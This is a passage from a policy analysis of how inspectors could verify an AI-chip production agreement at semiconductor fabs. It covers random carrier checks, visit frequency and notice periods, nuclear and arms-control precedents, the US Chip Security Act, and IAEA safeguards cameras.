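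An inspector can see whether a tool's load ports, the shelves at the front where the overhead transport sets down carriers, are in use. Lamps on many tools also show whether the machine is running, idle or faulty. If a tool listed as out of service keeps taking in carriers, the fab should explain why. The overall level of activity is much less useful, because an undeclared run that made up 1% of all carriers would add only one to every 99 declared, and nobody would notice that by watching.

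A track that disappears through a wall isn't evidence of cheating, because it may lead to another building. Intel's Oregon tracks link nine. Public descriptions disagree about where such systems begin and end. CNBC's *Inside Intel's new Arizona fab* (2025) reports 30 miles of track connecting five fabs, while MobileSyrup puts more than 30 miles in Fab 52 alone. Inspectors would have to follow each track to the wall and find its other end on the plan. They could also look for rooms missing from the drawings by measuring a hall with a laser and checking whether the walls match.

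The inspector depends on the fab for the items in the middle column. Anyone can read the number on a carrier within reach, but only the fab can look it up. If the carrier is on a ceiling rack, the fab has to bring it down first. A tool's screen may show the lot, the number of wafers and the name of the recipe (the tool's instructions for that step), but these all come from the same software.

Photomasks could be more revealing. Intel says a mask is a quartz plate six inches (15 cm) square and a quarter of an inch thick, and that one of its older designs, on a 14 nm process, needed 70 of them. An inspector could see the outline of the chip on a mask, though the lines within it are too fine to see. Scanners usually shrink the image fourfold, so a processor the size of an H100 would cover about 10 by 13 cm of the plate. A mask for a phone processor would normally carry several copies of a much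 smaller rectangle. An inspector who could look at one mask from a set might spot a badly disguised design, but the fab would choose how to show the mask and would have good reasons to keep it in its box.

The items in the right-hand column stay hidden even if the fab cooperates. One of them, the number of good chips per wafer, would let a fab cheat without an undeclared run, so no carrier, mask or tool on the floor would be out of place. Suppose the example fab truthfully reports 4,000 wafers a month of an AI processor, with 60 chips on each. If it reports that 50% of the chips work when 55% do, it hides three working chips per wafer, or 12,000 a month, the same number that the 400 undeclared wafers in the original example would yield.

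### Reading a patterned wafer

If the fab opens a carrier, a trained inspector can learn something from the wafers. A patterned wafer is covered in a grid of identical rectangles called dies, separated by narrow lines where a saw will later cut them into individual chips. The size of the dies is the most useful clue. A wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100, but for more than 600 phone processors of 100 square millimetres each. If the fab's records list a wafer as phone processors and it has 60 large dies, the records are wrong.

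Colour is a weaker clue. Thin transparent films reflect different colours depending on their thickness, like oil on water, and rows of fine lines split white light into a rainbow. An engineer who knows the process may be able to guess how far along a wafer is, and may see large blocks of memory as patches with a different sheen. But different products that have just been through the same step can look alike, and the same product changes colour whenever it gets a new film.

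The yellow light in the lithography bays makes colours harder to judge. TechFinitive's reporter remembered a copper worker at Fab 52 wearing an orange suit, while MobileSyrup's reporter saw pink. An inspector who wants to compare wafers by colour should ask to see them under white light, at a step where it will not spoil the resist.

Inspectors would see little on the wafers early in production. Each lot of wafers starts as blank silicon, and the grid of dies may be faint for some time after the scanner prints the first layer. If inspectors cannot see the grid for the first two weeks of a three-month cycle, they would learn nothing from the wafers in about 15% of carriers. Wasil and colleagues suggest sampling chips midway through production. The dies would usually be visible by then, but inspectors would need a microscope, and probably the design files, to find a required safeguard on them.

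Even late in production, inspectors cannot use die size to identify a forbidden design whose dies are similar to those of a permitted one. Some AI processors consist of several smaller dies. AMD's MI300X, for example, has eight computing dies, each roughly the size of a phone processor. NVIDIA has sold the same die, the AD102, in both a gaming card and a data-centre card, so inspecting the die would not distinguish the two products. A government that expected inspectors to look at wafers could choose a forbidden design whose dies matched those of a permitted one.

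Laboratory analysis would reveal more than an inspector could see on the floor. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), verifiers could infer various performance characteristics of a chip from its design files or from an independent teardown. The inspector could help by choosing which wafer goes to the laboratory.

### Would a visit reveal each violation?

**An unreported lot** is physically on the floor, but without records an inspector could not tell its carrier from any other. With a list of every declared carrier, the inspector might notice that this carrier's number is not on it. A careful cheat would give the carrier a plausible number, perhaps that of a test lot, and the inspector would then have to notice that its wafers had the dense pattern of a product rather than the plain films of many test wafers. The fab could reply that it was an engineering lot,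 which often contains actual product and so can look exactly like a production lot.

**A disguised design** would stay hidden as long as the wafer carriers stayed closed. The tools wouldn't reveal it, because one process can make many kinds of chip. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC makes both the Kirin 9000S phone processor and the Ascend 910B AI processor on 7 nm-class processes. An inspector who saw the wafers late in production could probably distinguish a large AI die from a small phone die, but not two dies of similar size from each other.

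The problem would remain even if an agreement banned AI chips altogether. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, If Anyone Builds It's notes on a draft treaty, points out that someone would still have to monitor fabs to ensure that they made only other chips.

**Extra wafers** of a declared product are the hardest to find, because everything about them is legitimate except their number. If the fab put them in separate carriers and left those carriers off its list, inspectors might catch them the same way they would catch an unreported lot. But the fab has at least three better ways to hide them.

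The fab could give two carriers the same number, so that either one matches the accounts when checked alone. Inspectors would have to find both to catch this. The fab could also spread the extra wafers across many carriers. If it declared 24 wafers in each carrier, it could produce 1% more by adding a 25th to roughly every fourth carrier. To catch this, inspectors would have to count the wafers in individual carriers. Counting is easy, because some carriers have transparent walls and tools normally detect which of the 25 slots are full. But a fab has ordinary reasons to move wafers between lots, and would probably blame any discrepancy on those.

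Under the third method, the fab could declare every wafer correctly until the last week and then report some good ones as scrap. An inspector who arrived before then would find that the carriers matched the records, because the records would still be true. Only someone who followed the wafers to the end and saw the scrap destroyed could detect the lie.

A floor visit alone would therefore be unlikely to reveal any of the three violations.

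### Checking carriers at random

Random checks of carriers would improve the odds. The example fab holds about 4,800 carriers, of which 48, or 1%, belong to the undeclared run. If inspectors check n carriers and recognise an undeclared one with probability r, their chance of finding at least one is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × r)^n

If r = 1, this is also the chance that the sample contains at least one undeclared carrier, whether or not the inspectors recognise it.

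| Carriers checked | Chance if inspectors recognise every undeclared carrier | Chance if they recognise one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 18% |
| 300 | 95% | 45% |
| 1,500 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

One in five is only an illustration, but it makes a large difference. With 300 checks, inspectors would almost certainly check an undeclared carrier at some point, but more often than not they would approve it. They would need about 1,500 checks to get back to 95%. It would therefore be worth spending more time on each carrier if that made inspectors much better at recognising the undeclared ones.

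An inspector is much less likely to catch a small violation. If the fab had a single undeclared carrier, enough for about 750 processors, 300 checks would have only a 6% chance of including it.

Inspectors would also find innocent mismatches. In 300 checks, they would encounter an average of three undeclared carriers and, if they recognised one in five, would identify 0.6 of them. If 1% of legitimate carriers had errors in their records, the same checks would find about three of these errors. Most mismatches would then be honest mistakes, so a single one should prompt a closer look rather than an accusation.

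The time needed depends on what counts as a check. If two inspectors working together need three minutes to walk to a carrier, read its number and compare it with the list, they would finish 300 carriers in 15 hours. A trained inspector who takes three breaks has about 6.8 hours on the floor in an eight-hour day, so the job would take a little over two days.

If the fab also has to send each carrier to a measuring tool and show the inspectors a wafer, 15 minutes per carrier seems more realistic. One pair would then need 75 hours, or 11 working days, for 300 carriers. Four pairs could do it in under three days if enough measuring tools were free. For 1,500 opened carriers, four pairs would need about 14 days. Nobody appears to have timed such checks, so a trial at a willing fab could change these figures considerably.

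**The calculation assumes that inspectors choose carriers at random.** They can't draw from the production list, because the undeclared carriers aren't on it. They also shouldn't pick only carriers within reach, since the fab could keep the undeclared ones near the ceiling. They could instead number every load port, storage slot and rack position on the building plan, draw positions at random, and ask for whatever is there. If the plan showed 10,000 positions for the 4,800 carriers, about half the draws would be empty, and inspectors would need around 625 draws to check 300 carriers. For carriers in motion, they could name a point on the track and ask for the next one to pass it.

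**It also assumes that the host does not influence which carriers inspectors check.** If the fab could keep half of the undeclared carriers out of the inspectors' reach, 300 checks would include at least one of the rest 78% of the time instead of 95%. If it could move all 48 to a place that inspectors never sampled, no number of checks would find them. Inspectors should therefore announce one position at a time and have a colleague watch it until the carrier comes down. If they handed over all 300 positions at the start, the fab could rearrange its storage before they finished checking.

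### What else an inspector gains by being there

A visit lets inspectors compare the floor with the plans and records before the fab has time to prepare an answer. The manufacturing execution system can't move or process a lot missing from its records, so unless staff handled an undeclared lot by hand, the fab would need true records for its own use and an edited version for the inspectors. It would have to keep the two consistent while thousands of carriers moved. An audit of the software's logs might expose the edits later, but an inspector on the floor can pick a carrier and ask at once what it is and where it will go next.

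The inspector could then follow the carrier. Business Insider reports that a chip at Intel goes through about 2,000 steps over three months, or nearly one an hour including the waiting between tools. An inspector would therefore see six or seven steps during a day on the floor. If the carrier goes where the records predicted, the records are probably accurate for that lot. This would do little to reveal a disguised design, because two products made with the same process follow similar routes. At a scanner, however, the inspector could check whether the number on the mask box matched the declared product.

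Physical checks can also fail if someone stages what inspectors see. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a survey of ways to verify compliance with US export controls, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) give a data-centre example from the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly helped smuggle servers to China and, to deceive inspectors, replaced them with non-working replicas that carried copied labels and serial-number stickers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identities of everyone who accompanies them, examine labels for tampering and test whether equipment works.

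In a fab, inspectors should likewise not accept a carrier's label as proof of its contents, and should see a tool take in wafers before they record it as working. Impersonation would be easier than in a data centre, because cleanroom suits leave only the eyes or a narrow strip of the face uncovered. TechFinitive remarked that Intel's own chief executive is hard to spot in a photograph the company published of a visiting group. Staff at the Oregon fab told Business Insider that they often recognise one another by the way they walk. An inspector would have to check faces and badges before people put on their hoods.

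**Interviews** may be the most valuable thing a visit adds. Wasil and colleagues warn that a government could physically or digitally prevent employees from contacting inspectors. They suggest regular in-person conversations, an idea they credit to Baker, so that workers with something to report don't have to find a way to send a message. The cleanroom is a bad place to talk because it is noisy and people wear hoods. Inspectors could meet employees in a private room outside it and choose them at random, so that nobody stands out for having asked to talk.

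Many employees would have nothing to reveal. A technician who repairs an etcher doesn't need to know which chips pass through it, and might maintain it for years without suspecting the undeclared run. The people who plan production, release lots, manage masks or dispose of scrap are more likely to know, but even they could be mistaken about who really owns a design, and so unable to tell an inspector. Patel and colleagues claim, for example, that Huawei got around TSMC's weak checks on end customers and obtained thousands of advanced wafers through other companies, including the chip designer Sophgo.

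Questions can be useful even when people lie. Baker describes how Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency that some suspicious material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid. In a fab, inspectors could ask two shift managers separately why a certain lot had been waiting for nine days, and compare their answers with the records. A government that had rehearsed a story about its official production figures could hardly have rehearsed one for each of 4,800 carriers.

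Deterrence is harder to measure. Baker found no case in which a state had diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection system for countries without nuclear weapons. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to, but never did. This is only modest evidence that inspectors deter cheating, because Iraq dropped its plan after bombing destroyed equipment it needed. A fab inspector also mostly sees boxes, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure the material they are guarding.

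Some states built secret nuclear facilities outside the declared ones. If inspections only pushed cheating out of declared fabs in the same way, they would still help a chip agreement a lot, because a secret fab for advanced chips is much harder to build and supply than a secret nuclear facility. A 45% chance of discovery might deter a fab's managers, who would also have to rely on every planner and mask handler involved to keep quiet, but a government that wanted the chips badly might accept the risk.

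### Would inspectors learn more at the exits?

Several authors would put most of the effort somewhere other than the cleanroom floor. Baker would count production using instruments, purchase records and monitoring at the gates rather than inspectors walking the floor. Uppsala University would rely first on a network that monitors data such as electricity use and semiconductor exports, with on-site inspections as a second layer. The notes from If Anyone Builds It suggest monitoring memory production, packaging, testing and server assembly as well as the fab.

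Counting wafers at the exits is easier than tracking them inside. The example fab has 4,800 carriers inside, in constant motion and at every stage of completion. But only 40,000 wafers a month leave it, which would fill 1,600 boxes, or about 53 a day. A small team at the exits could count every box. Wafers from the undeclared run would have to leave in 16 boxes a month, about one every two days. They would also be finished, which is when their dies are easiest to recognise.

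An exit count would catch unreported lots and extra wafers, including good wafers that the fab had reported as scrap, if the observers also checked the waste. It would be less decisive for a disguised design of the usual size, which would look no different at the gate. The count would also come late, because an undeclared lot might spend three months in the fab before anyone could notice it. Even then, the chips would need packaging before anyone could use them.

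Baker's approach is better than walking the floor for counting production, but it depends on facts that only people inside can confirm. Observers at the gates need to know there is no other way out, such as a track to the next building or a hatch in the subfab. An instrument that counts wafers on a scanner is useful only if it is on every scanner and nobody has bypassed it. Electricity and purchase data can show that something is wrong, but not which of the 4,800 carriers to open. An agreement with a limited budget could post permanent observers at the exits and send inspectors inside mainly to check the building, the tools and the instruments, with carrier checks and interviews on each visit.

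## How often would inspectors have to come, and with how much warning?

Inspectors would need to visit about once a month, on days the fab cannot predict, to have a good chance of finding a year-long undeclared run. They would also need to give little warning, because a fab could send the 48 undeclared carriers out of the building in under an hour. Even the two hours' notice that nuclear inspectors give would be too long unless someone watched the exits in the meantime.

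### How long a wafer stays in the fab

Inspectors can find an undeclared wafer only while it is in the fab, so how often they need to visit depends on cycle time, which is how long a wafer takes to go through production. Fabs usually measure this in days per mask layer, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* puts the average at 1 to 1.5 days. At that rate, a chip with 70 masks, like the older Intel design mentioned earlier, takes 70 to 105 days. The industry association SEMI gives an average of four months for a very large fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month. The 90 days assumed for the example fab are therefore typical, or perhaps a little short.

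Wafers spend most of that time waiting. A SemiWiki forum contributor called jms_embedded compared published figures of one to two days per layer and estimated that processing takes only 5 to 16 hours of this. By that informal estimate, 70 layers would take between 15 and 47 days with no waiting.

Fabs already let urgent lots go ahead of others, so a cheating fab could plausibly get wafers out in 45 days, and in principle much sooner. But each tool has to be free when an urgent carrier arrives, which makes other lots wait. A fab could rush one or two carriers without attracting attention. If it rushed 48, declared products would probably fall behind schedule, and the planners would ask why.

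The long-term trend in production times favours inspectors. Robert Leachman, an operations researcher at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that chips take much longer to make than they used to, because process complexity has grown faster than tool productivity.

### The chance that a visit overlaps with a hidden batch

Suppose the example fab secretly starts 48 carriers on the same day and makes no other undeclared wafers. The batch stays in the building for L days, and inspectors come every T days. If the fab doesn't plan the batch around the visits, the chance that at least one visit falls within those L days is L/T, up to 100%.

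| Interval between visits | Normal batch (90 days) | Rushed batch (45 days) | Fastest conceivable batch (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| 90 days | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Inspectors can be in the same building as the batch and still miss it. Suppose that each visit has a 20% chance of finding the batch if it is there. In the example fab, this is roughly what two inspectors could achieve in one day by checking 110 random carriers, if they recognised one in five of the undeclared ones. After n visits, their chance of having found it is:

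P = 1 − (1 − 0.2)^n

A normal batch would be in the fab for three monthly visits. If each visit has a 20% chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one does is 49%. With a visit every 180 days, there is only a 50% chance that one happens while the batch is there, so the chance of detection falls to 10%, or 5% if the fab rushes the batch.

An undeclared run that continues all year is easier to find because it is there at every visit. Two visits a year would have a 36% chance of finding it, four would have 59%, and twelve would have 93%.

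These figures are for 48 hidden carriers. If the fab hid only one, a day of checks would have about a 0.5% chance of finding it, and three monthly visits would have less than a 2% chance. Periodic visits could therefore make sustained cheating risky, but they would do almost nothing to stop a fab from making a few hundred illegal chips once.

Inspectors also need to find an undeclared run early. If they visit monthly, there is a 51% chance that they will make three visits without finding the run before its first wafers are finished. They would then need about another 4.5 months on average to find it, during which the fab would make 54,000 processors. Averaged over all cases, the fab would therefore make about 28,000 processors (51% of 54,000) before inspectors found the run. The same calculation for quarterly visits gives about 130,000. Baker counts 10,000 to 100,000 chips as a serious violation,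 so quarterly visits would often be too late, and monthly visits sometimes would be.

Monthly visits would be frequent by nuclear standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or just over two per facility, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, the Uppsala University proposal discussed earlier. But there are few advanced fabs. If inspectors visited 20 of them every month, they would make 240 visits a year, less than a tenth of the IAEA's total.

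### Why the dates should be random

A cheating fab would plan around visits it could predict. If inspectors came every 180 days, the fab could start a 90-day batch the day after they left and ship it three months before they returned. A batch started at a random time would have a 50% chance of overlapping with a visit, but this one would have none. Quarterly visits on fixed dates would leave barely enough time for a normal batch, but a rushed one would ship six weeks before the next visit. A fixed schedule works only if the interval between visits is shorter than the fastest possible cycle time, which might mean a visit every two weeks.

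Choosing one random day in each quarter is better but still leaves a gap. If inspectors come on day 5 of a 90-day quarter, the fab's operators know they can't return for at least 85 days. A normal batch started on day 6 would leave on day 96, so the next quarter's visit would have only about a 7% chance of overlapping with it.

A daily lottery would leave the fab no safe period to exploit. If inspectors had a 1 in 30 chance of coming on any given day, the fab could not use yesterday's visit to predict whether they would come today. The disadvantage is that the time between visits would vary, so about 5% of normal batches and 22% of rushed ones would go through the fab without a single visit. Over a year, the chance of finding a continuous run would be 91%, slightly below the 93% for exactly twelve visits.

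The draw for inspection times has to include nights and weekends. Fabs run all the time, so a team that came only during a 40-hour working week would leave about three-quarters of the week uninspected. The inspectorate could also give a neutral party a sealed list of the dates drawn. If the fab later complained that inspectors had timed a visit to catch a rival's product launch, the neutral party could settle the dispute by checking the date against the list.

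### When every visit fails for the same reason

The 93% figure assumes that each visit has an independent chance of detection. That would be wrong if the fab used the same good hiding place every time.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the fab has a way of hiding the run that always defeats the inspectors, and that otherwise each visit has a 40% chance of finding it. A single visit still has a 20% chance overall. But three visits now have a 39% chance of finding the run instead of 49%, and twelve have a 50% chance instead of 93%. Further visits would add almost nothing. The inspectors would do better to change their methods, for example by starting in the subfab one month and at the loading dock the next, or by sending a different team with its own way of choosing carriers.

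Repeated visits can also work better than the formula suggests, because inspectors can keep notes. If they record 110 carriers in January, they can ask in February what happened to each one. At Intel's pace of about 2,000 steps in three months, a production lot should have gone through more than 600 steps between visits. If the fab described a carrier as a test lot in January and its wafers have gained 20 layers of circuitry by February, the fab would need to explain the discrepancy.

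### What a fab could change before inspectors arrive

With an hour's warning, staff could clear their screens, put mask boxes away and send a few dozen carriers elsewhere. The 48 carriers of the undeclared run, with their wafers, would weigh roughly 400 kilograms and fit in a van.

With a day's warning, the fab could also edit its records to make them consistent, tell each shift what to say, and move a set of photomasks off-site. With a week, it could rehearse difficult interviews, destroy wafers or complete nearly finished ones, remove some small tools, and make a production room look like a storeroom.

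Some evidence would remain even if a fab had a week's warning. Removing an EUV scanner would leave a large gap with pipes and power cables leading to it. The fab would also struggle to hide a large undeclared run. If a quarter of its production were undeclared, it would have to move about 1,200 carriers, which would take 20 hours at one a minute, and then find somewhere clean to keep them. Announced visits are therefore enough to find hidden scanners or large-scale cheating. Short notice matters most for small runs, which inspectors are most likely to miss.

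A fab that hides an undeclared run by moving its carriers out loses some production. Fabs limit the time between some steps because a freshly cleaned or etched surface reacts with air and moisture, so wafers that wait too long may need to be reworked or scrapped. If the fab stopped the undeclared run for one week in every quarter, it would lose about 8% of the run's output, plus any spoiled wafers. A government that badly wanted the chips would probably accept that loss.

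### When the warning really begins

A treaty might count the notice period from a formal announcement, but a fab can start hiding things as soon as anyone tells it that inspectors are coming. If inspectors apply for a visa for each trip, the host government may know weeks in advance. If they already have visas, it may learn of the visit from an airline's passenger list. After landing, inspectors still have to go through immigration and drive to the fab, where gate checks and gowning add at least 20 minutes, and much more on a first visit.

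Most of this delay is avoidable. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that many countries have accepted, a state must give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. These visas would cut the warning from weeks to about the length of a flight. If the inspectors lived an hour's drive away and told nobody where they were going, the warning would be only the time they took to get from the gate to the cleanroom.

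Under the 1987 INF Treaty on missiles, a team making a short-notice inspection of a missile base announced its arrival in the country at least 16 hours ahead but named the site only after it landed. The host then had nine hours to take the team there. The same rule would help in Taiwan or the United States, which have several advanced fabs, but not in a country with only one.

The host government is a particular problem because it normally supplies liaison officers and drivers, and it might be behind the undeclared run. A law against tip-offs, like the American one for safety inspections, won't help if the government wants the fab to know an inspection is coming. An agreement should let inspectors drive themselves and go straight to the gate.

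Wafers should also stop leaving the building as soon as the inspectors arrive, though they could keep moving between tools inside. One inspector could watch the loading dock and another any bridge to the next building, while the fab handed over a sealed copy of its current carrier list. The example fab ships about 53 boxes a day, so stopping shipments for two hours would delay four or five. If the exits already had cameras that the inspectors trusted, the halt could begin before anyone reached the exits.

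### How much warning other inspectors give

Nuclear, chemical and missile inspections have used very different notice periods.

| Inspection | Warning | What inspectors reach |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, uranium enrichment halls | Unannounced, with entry within 2 hours | Inside the hall |
| IAEA, elsewhere on a nuclear site (Additional Protocol) | 24 hours, or 2 during another inspection there | Any place on the site |
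| Chemical plants, Schedule 2 | At least 48 hours | Declared plant |
| Chemical plants, Schedule 3 | At least 120 hours | Declared plant |
| Chemical challenge inspection | At least 12 hours before arrival in the country, then up to 108 before entry | Any suspected site, under managed access |
| INF missile plants | None, as inspectors lived there | Gates only |

Uranium enrichment halls are the closest match to a fab. They hold rows of centrifuges whose design is secret, and an operator licensed to make reactor fuel could misuse them to make material for bombs. In the early 1980s, a group of countries with centrifuge technology agreed to let inspectors make a limited number of unannounced visits to these halls, usually given as 4 to 12 a year depending on the plant. The operator must let inspectors in within two hours of their request.

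Two hours is short enough at a centrifuge plant because an operator who had rearranged the pipes between centrifuges would find it hard to put them back in that time, and because uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up on a cloth and analyse later. A wafer carrier taken out of a fab may leave no trace except in the fab's software. An agreement on chips that copied the two-hour limit without stopping carriers from leaving during that time would therefore be much weaker than the nuclear rule, despite having the same limit.

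The notice periods in the Chemical Weapons Convention would be weaker still. The convention sorts chemicals into schedules by their danger and civilian uses. A plant that makes Schedule 3 chemicals, which have large-scale commercial uses, gets five days' warning. This may be tolerable for a plant with reactors and pipework too big to hide, but it would give a fab time to clear out the whole undeclared run and prepare the paperwork.

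Even in a challenge inspection, which a member state can request when it suspects cheating, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could take 120 hours to get inside. That is 12 hours' notice before they reach the point of entry, plus up to 108 hours after they arrive there. The convention partly makes up for this delay by having someone monitor the site's exits while the two sides negotiate.

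No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from past treaties that states don't use formal challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power, though they give this only one line and leave fuller analysis to later work. The concern fits AI chips well, because under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a state that suspected the United States or China would have to accuse one of the agreement's two sponsors.

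A lottery avoids this problem because no government has to accuse anyone. Similarly, Baker reports that the IAEA investigates suspect nuclear sites much more often in countries with an Additional Protocol, where doing so is politically much easier. Challenge inspections would still be useful for following up a tip, but an agreement should not depend on them for routine detection.

The INF Treaty is the best-known precedent for stationing inspectors at a site continuously. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how 30 Americans lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and checked the traffic leaving it for banned SS-20 missiles, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. This arrangement shows that rival powers can tolerate each other's inspectors beside a sensitive factory for years. It is weaker evidence that a government would allow inspectors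 to be stationed inside one, because neither side could enter the production buildings.

The missile inspectors also had an easier job. A missile is too big to be taken out in a van, and a factory makes few enough for inspectors to measure every container that could hold one. They could also have a few missile canisters opened each year, much as inspectors could choose a few carriers to open at a fab's exit.

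### What "periodic" means in a US chip bill

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). One permitted mechanism is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved user's site, so how often inspectors come could depend heavily on how "periodic" is interpreted.

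Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not require audits to be random or at short notice. A smuggler who knew the date could move chips around before the auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism seems right, since an audit every January would be periodic, and so would one on a random day each month. The Commerce Department could write stricter rules, but the word "periodic" would not require it to.

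The department might not require audits, which are one of several options, alongside checks of a chip's location and written assurances from a reliable company. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) mentions audits only as a possibility. The office expects the bill to require ten more full-time staff, costing $12 million up to 2031, to work on regulations, licences, unlicensed exporters and reports to Congress. That leaves little room for frequent visits abroad by government auditors.

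The bill is also about chip users, not fabs. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version offered in June for the annual defence bill, kept the wording on periodic audits. It would exempt companies that make chips designed by others, as TSMC does for NVIDIA and other customers.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. In July, congressional leaders were planning to add it and two other export-control bills to the Senate's defence package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the plan for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His approval was the last one needed to attach the bills, and Congress was expected to release the text within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to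 Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

Negotiators could avoid the ambiguity by writing numbers into a fab agreement. They could set an average of 12 visits a year on randomly chosen dates, require the fab to stop all outgoing wafers and masks when the team reaches the gate, and give it 45 minutes to let a trained team onto the floor. They should also specify what happens if the fab misses that deadline, since otherwise it could delay inspectors with an excuse such as a badge problem.

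### Three schedules for the example fab

The table compares announced quarterly visits, random visits about once a month, and inspectors who work at the fab every weekday. In each case, two inspectors check 110 carriers a day, and each visit lasts one day. A surprise visit has a 20% chance of finding the undeclared run. The 5% chance for an announced visit is a guess at the effect of a week's warning and may be too high.

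| | Announced quarterly visits | Random monthly visits | Resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a year-long run | 19% | 91% | Over 99% within a month |
| Chance of finding one rushed batch of 48 carriers | None if the fab times it well | 26% | Over 99% |
| Days on the floor each year | 4 | About 12 | About 250 |
| Burden on the fab | Low and easy to plan | Escorts on call at all hours | Permanent office and daily escorts |
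| Exposure of secrets | Low, as staff can prepare | Moderate | High |

Quarterly visits with a week's notice are a poor way to look for undeclared wafers, but they would be useful for checking the floor plan, counting the scanners and servicing any instruments the inspectors had installed. An agreement could combine a few announced visits for those jobs with random checks of wafer carriers.

Resident inspectors do very well in the table because they make as many checks in 12 working days as monthly visitors make in a year. They would also probably find the run before its first wafers were finished. Even if only a single carrier were hidden, they would have about a 26% chance of finding it within a normal cycle time. But all these figures assume that each day brings an independent chance of detection. If there were a 50% chance that the fab had a hiding place inspectors never sampled, neither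 resident inspectors nor monthly visitors could have more than a 50% chance of success.

Fab staff would also know where resident inspectors were, and would soon learn when they took lunch and which aisles they preferred. The inspectors would therefore need to randomize their routes and working hours as well. After a few years, they might become friendly with the people they were supposed to check. Rotating inspectors would help, although each replacement would need time to learn the building.

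Most of the burden of random visits is staying ready for them. The visits themselves would need only two escorts for 12 days a year, but the fab would have to keep suitable people on every shift, including on public holidays. It could train some of its existing shift supervisors as escorts. Resident inspectors would need about 500 escort-days a year, unless the fab let them walk some aisles alone.

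Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle, because checks for undeclared wafers could also reveal each customer's share of production. Suppose one customer accounts for 20% of a fab's production and inspectors can see customers' names on the carrier list. A year of monthly visits would give them 1,320 random observations, enough to estimate that customer's share to within about two percentage points. Resident inspectors could estimate it to within half a point and would notice within weeks if the customer cut its orders. Replacing customers' names with codes would help if the fab changed the codes regularly, but inspectors should still see the real name if a carrier doesn't match its record.

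A mixture of the missile and nuclear arrangements would probably suit a fab best. The permanent observers at the exits could live nearby, as at Votkinsk, and some would go inside on days chosen at random. They would already have badges, visas and training, so the fab would get less than an hour's warning. Their colleagues would already be watching the exits. Being inside on only about 12 days a year would limit what the inspectors could learn about customers and new processes.

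Governments might not accept this at first. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. An agreement on chips could likewise begin with announced visits, as long as it set a date for the move to random ones. It would be unwise to wait for a failure before making that change. Policymakers greatly strengthened nuclear verification only after Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

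## Could cameras stand in for inspectors?

Cameras could do much of the watching at a fab's exits, but they could not replace the inspectors who go inside. A camera can show that nobody has opened a certain door since March, or that a box left the building at 3 a.m., but it can't show which chips are in the box, because a closed carrier hides its wafers from cameras and people alike.

Nuclear inspectors use cameras to preserve "continuity of knowledge". Suppose inspectors count a fab's scanners in January and leave a camera facing the only door big enough for one. If the pictures show that no scanner has gone through by February, the January count still holds. But the camera can't correct a mistake in that count.

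Cameras would also make a short warning less dangerous. In the example fab, two hours' notice is enough for staff to drive the 48 undeclared carriers away. But only four or five carriers normally leave in that time, so 48 would be obvious in the pictures even without an inspector there.

### How a safeguards camera works

The IAEA has the best-developed camera system. It has almost finished replacing its older cameras with those of its Next Generation Surveillance System, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

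Each camera sits in a housing that shows whether anyone has opened it. Inside, a second protected unit holds the image sensor, the main electronics and the secret numbers, called keys, that the camera uses for cryptography. Breaking into this unit destroys the keys, and the camera can then no longer produce pictures the inspectors would accept.

The camera takes still pictures, at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more, because stills save battery power and are easier to analyse than film (IAEA Bulletin, 2016). The interval has to be shorter than the event that inspectors want to catch. Moving a cask of spent nuclear fuel takes hours, so a picture every ten minutes is enough. Someone could carry a box of wafers across a loading dock in 20 seconds, so a fab camera would need to take a picture every few seconds or have a sensor that triggers it when something passes.

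The camera then signs and encrypts each picture. To sign a picture, the camera combines it with a secret key to produce a long number. The inspectors have a matching key, which they can use to check this number but not to create one, and the check fails if anyone has changed even a single pixel. Encryption stops outsiders from viewing the picture. The IAEA describes three layers of cryptographic protection, as well as batteries that keep the camera running for long periods without outside power.

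The system stores copies of its pictures in the camera and in a sealed cabinet nearby. It can send them to the inspectorate over a network or hold them until inspectors visit. Software picks out the pictures that show movement, and an inspector checks whether the movement matches what the operator reported.

At the end of 2024, the IAEA had 1,359 cameras at 231 facilities in 33 states and Taiwan, or about six per facility. It also shared the use of 411 cameras owned by state or regional authorities. Taiwan, whose fabs would matter most to an agreement, is therefore already used to an international agency's cameras.

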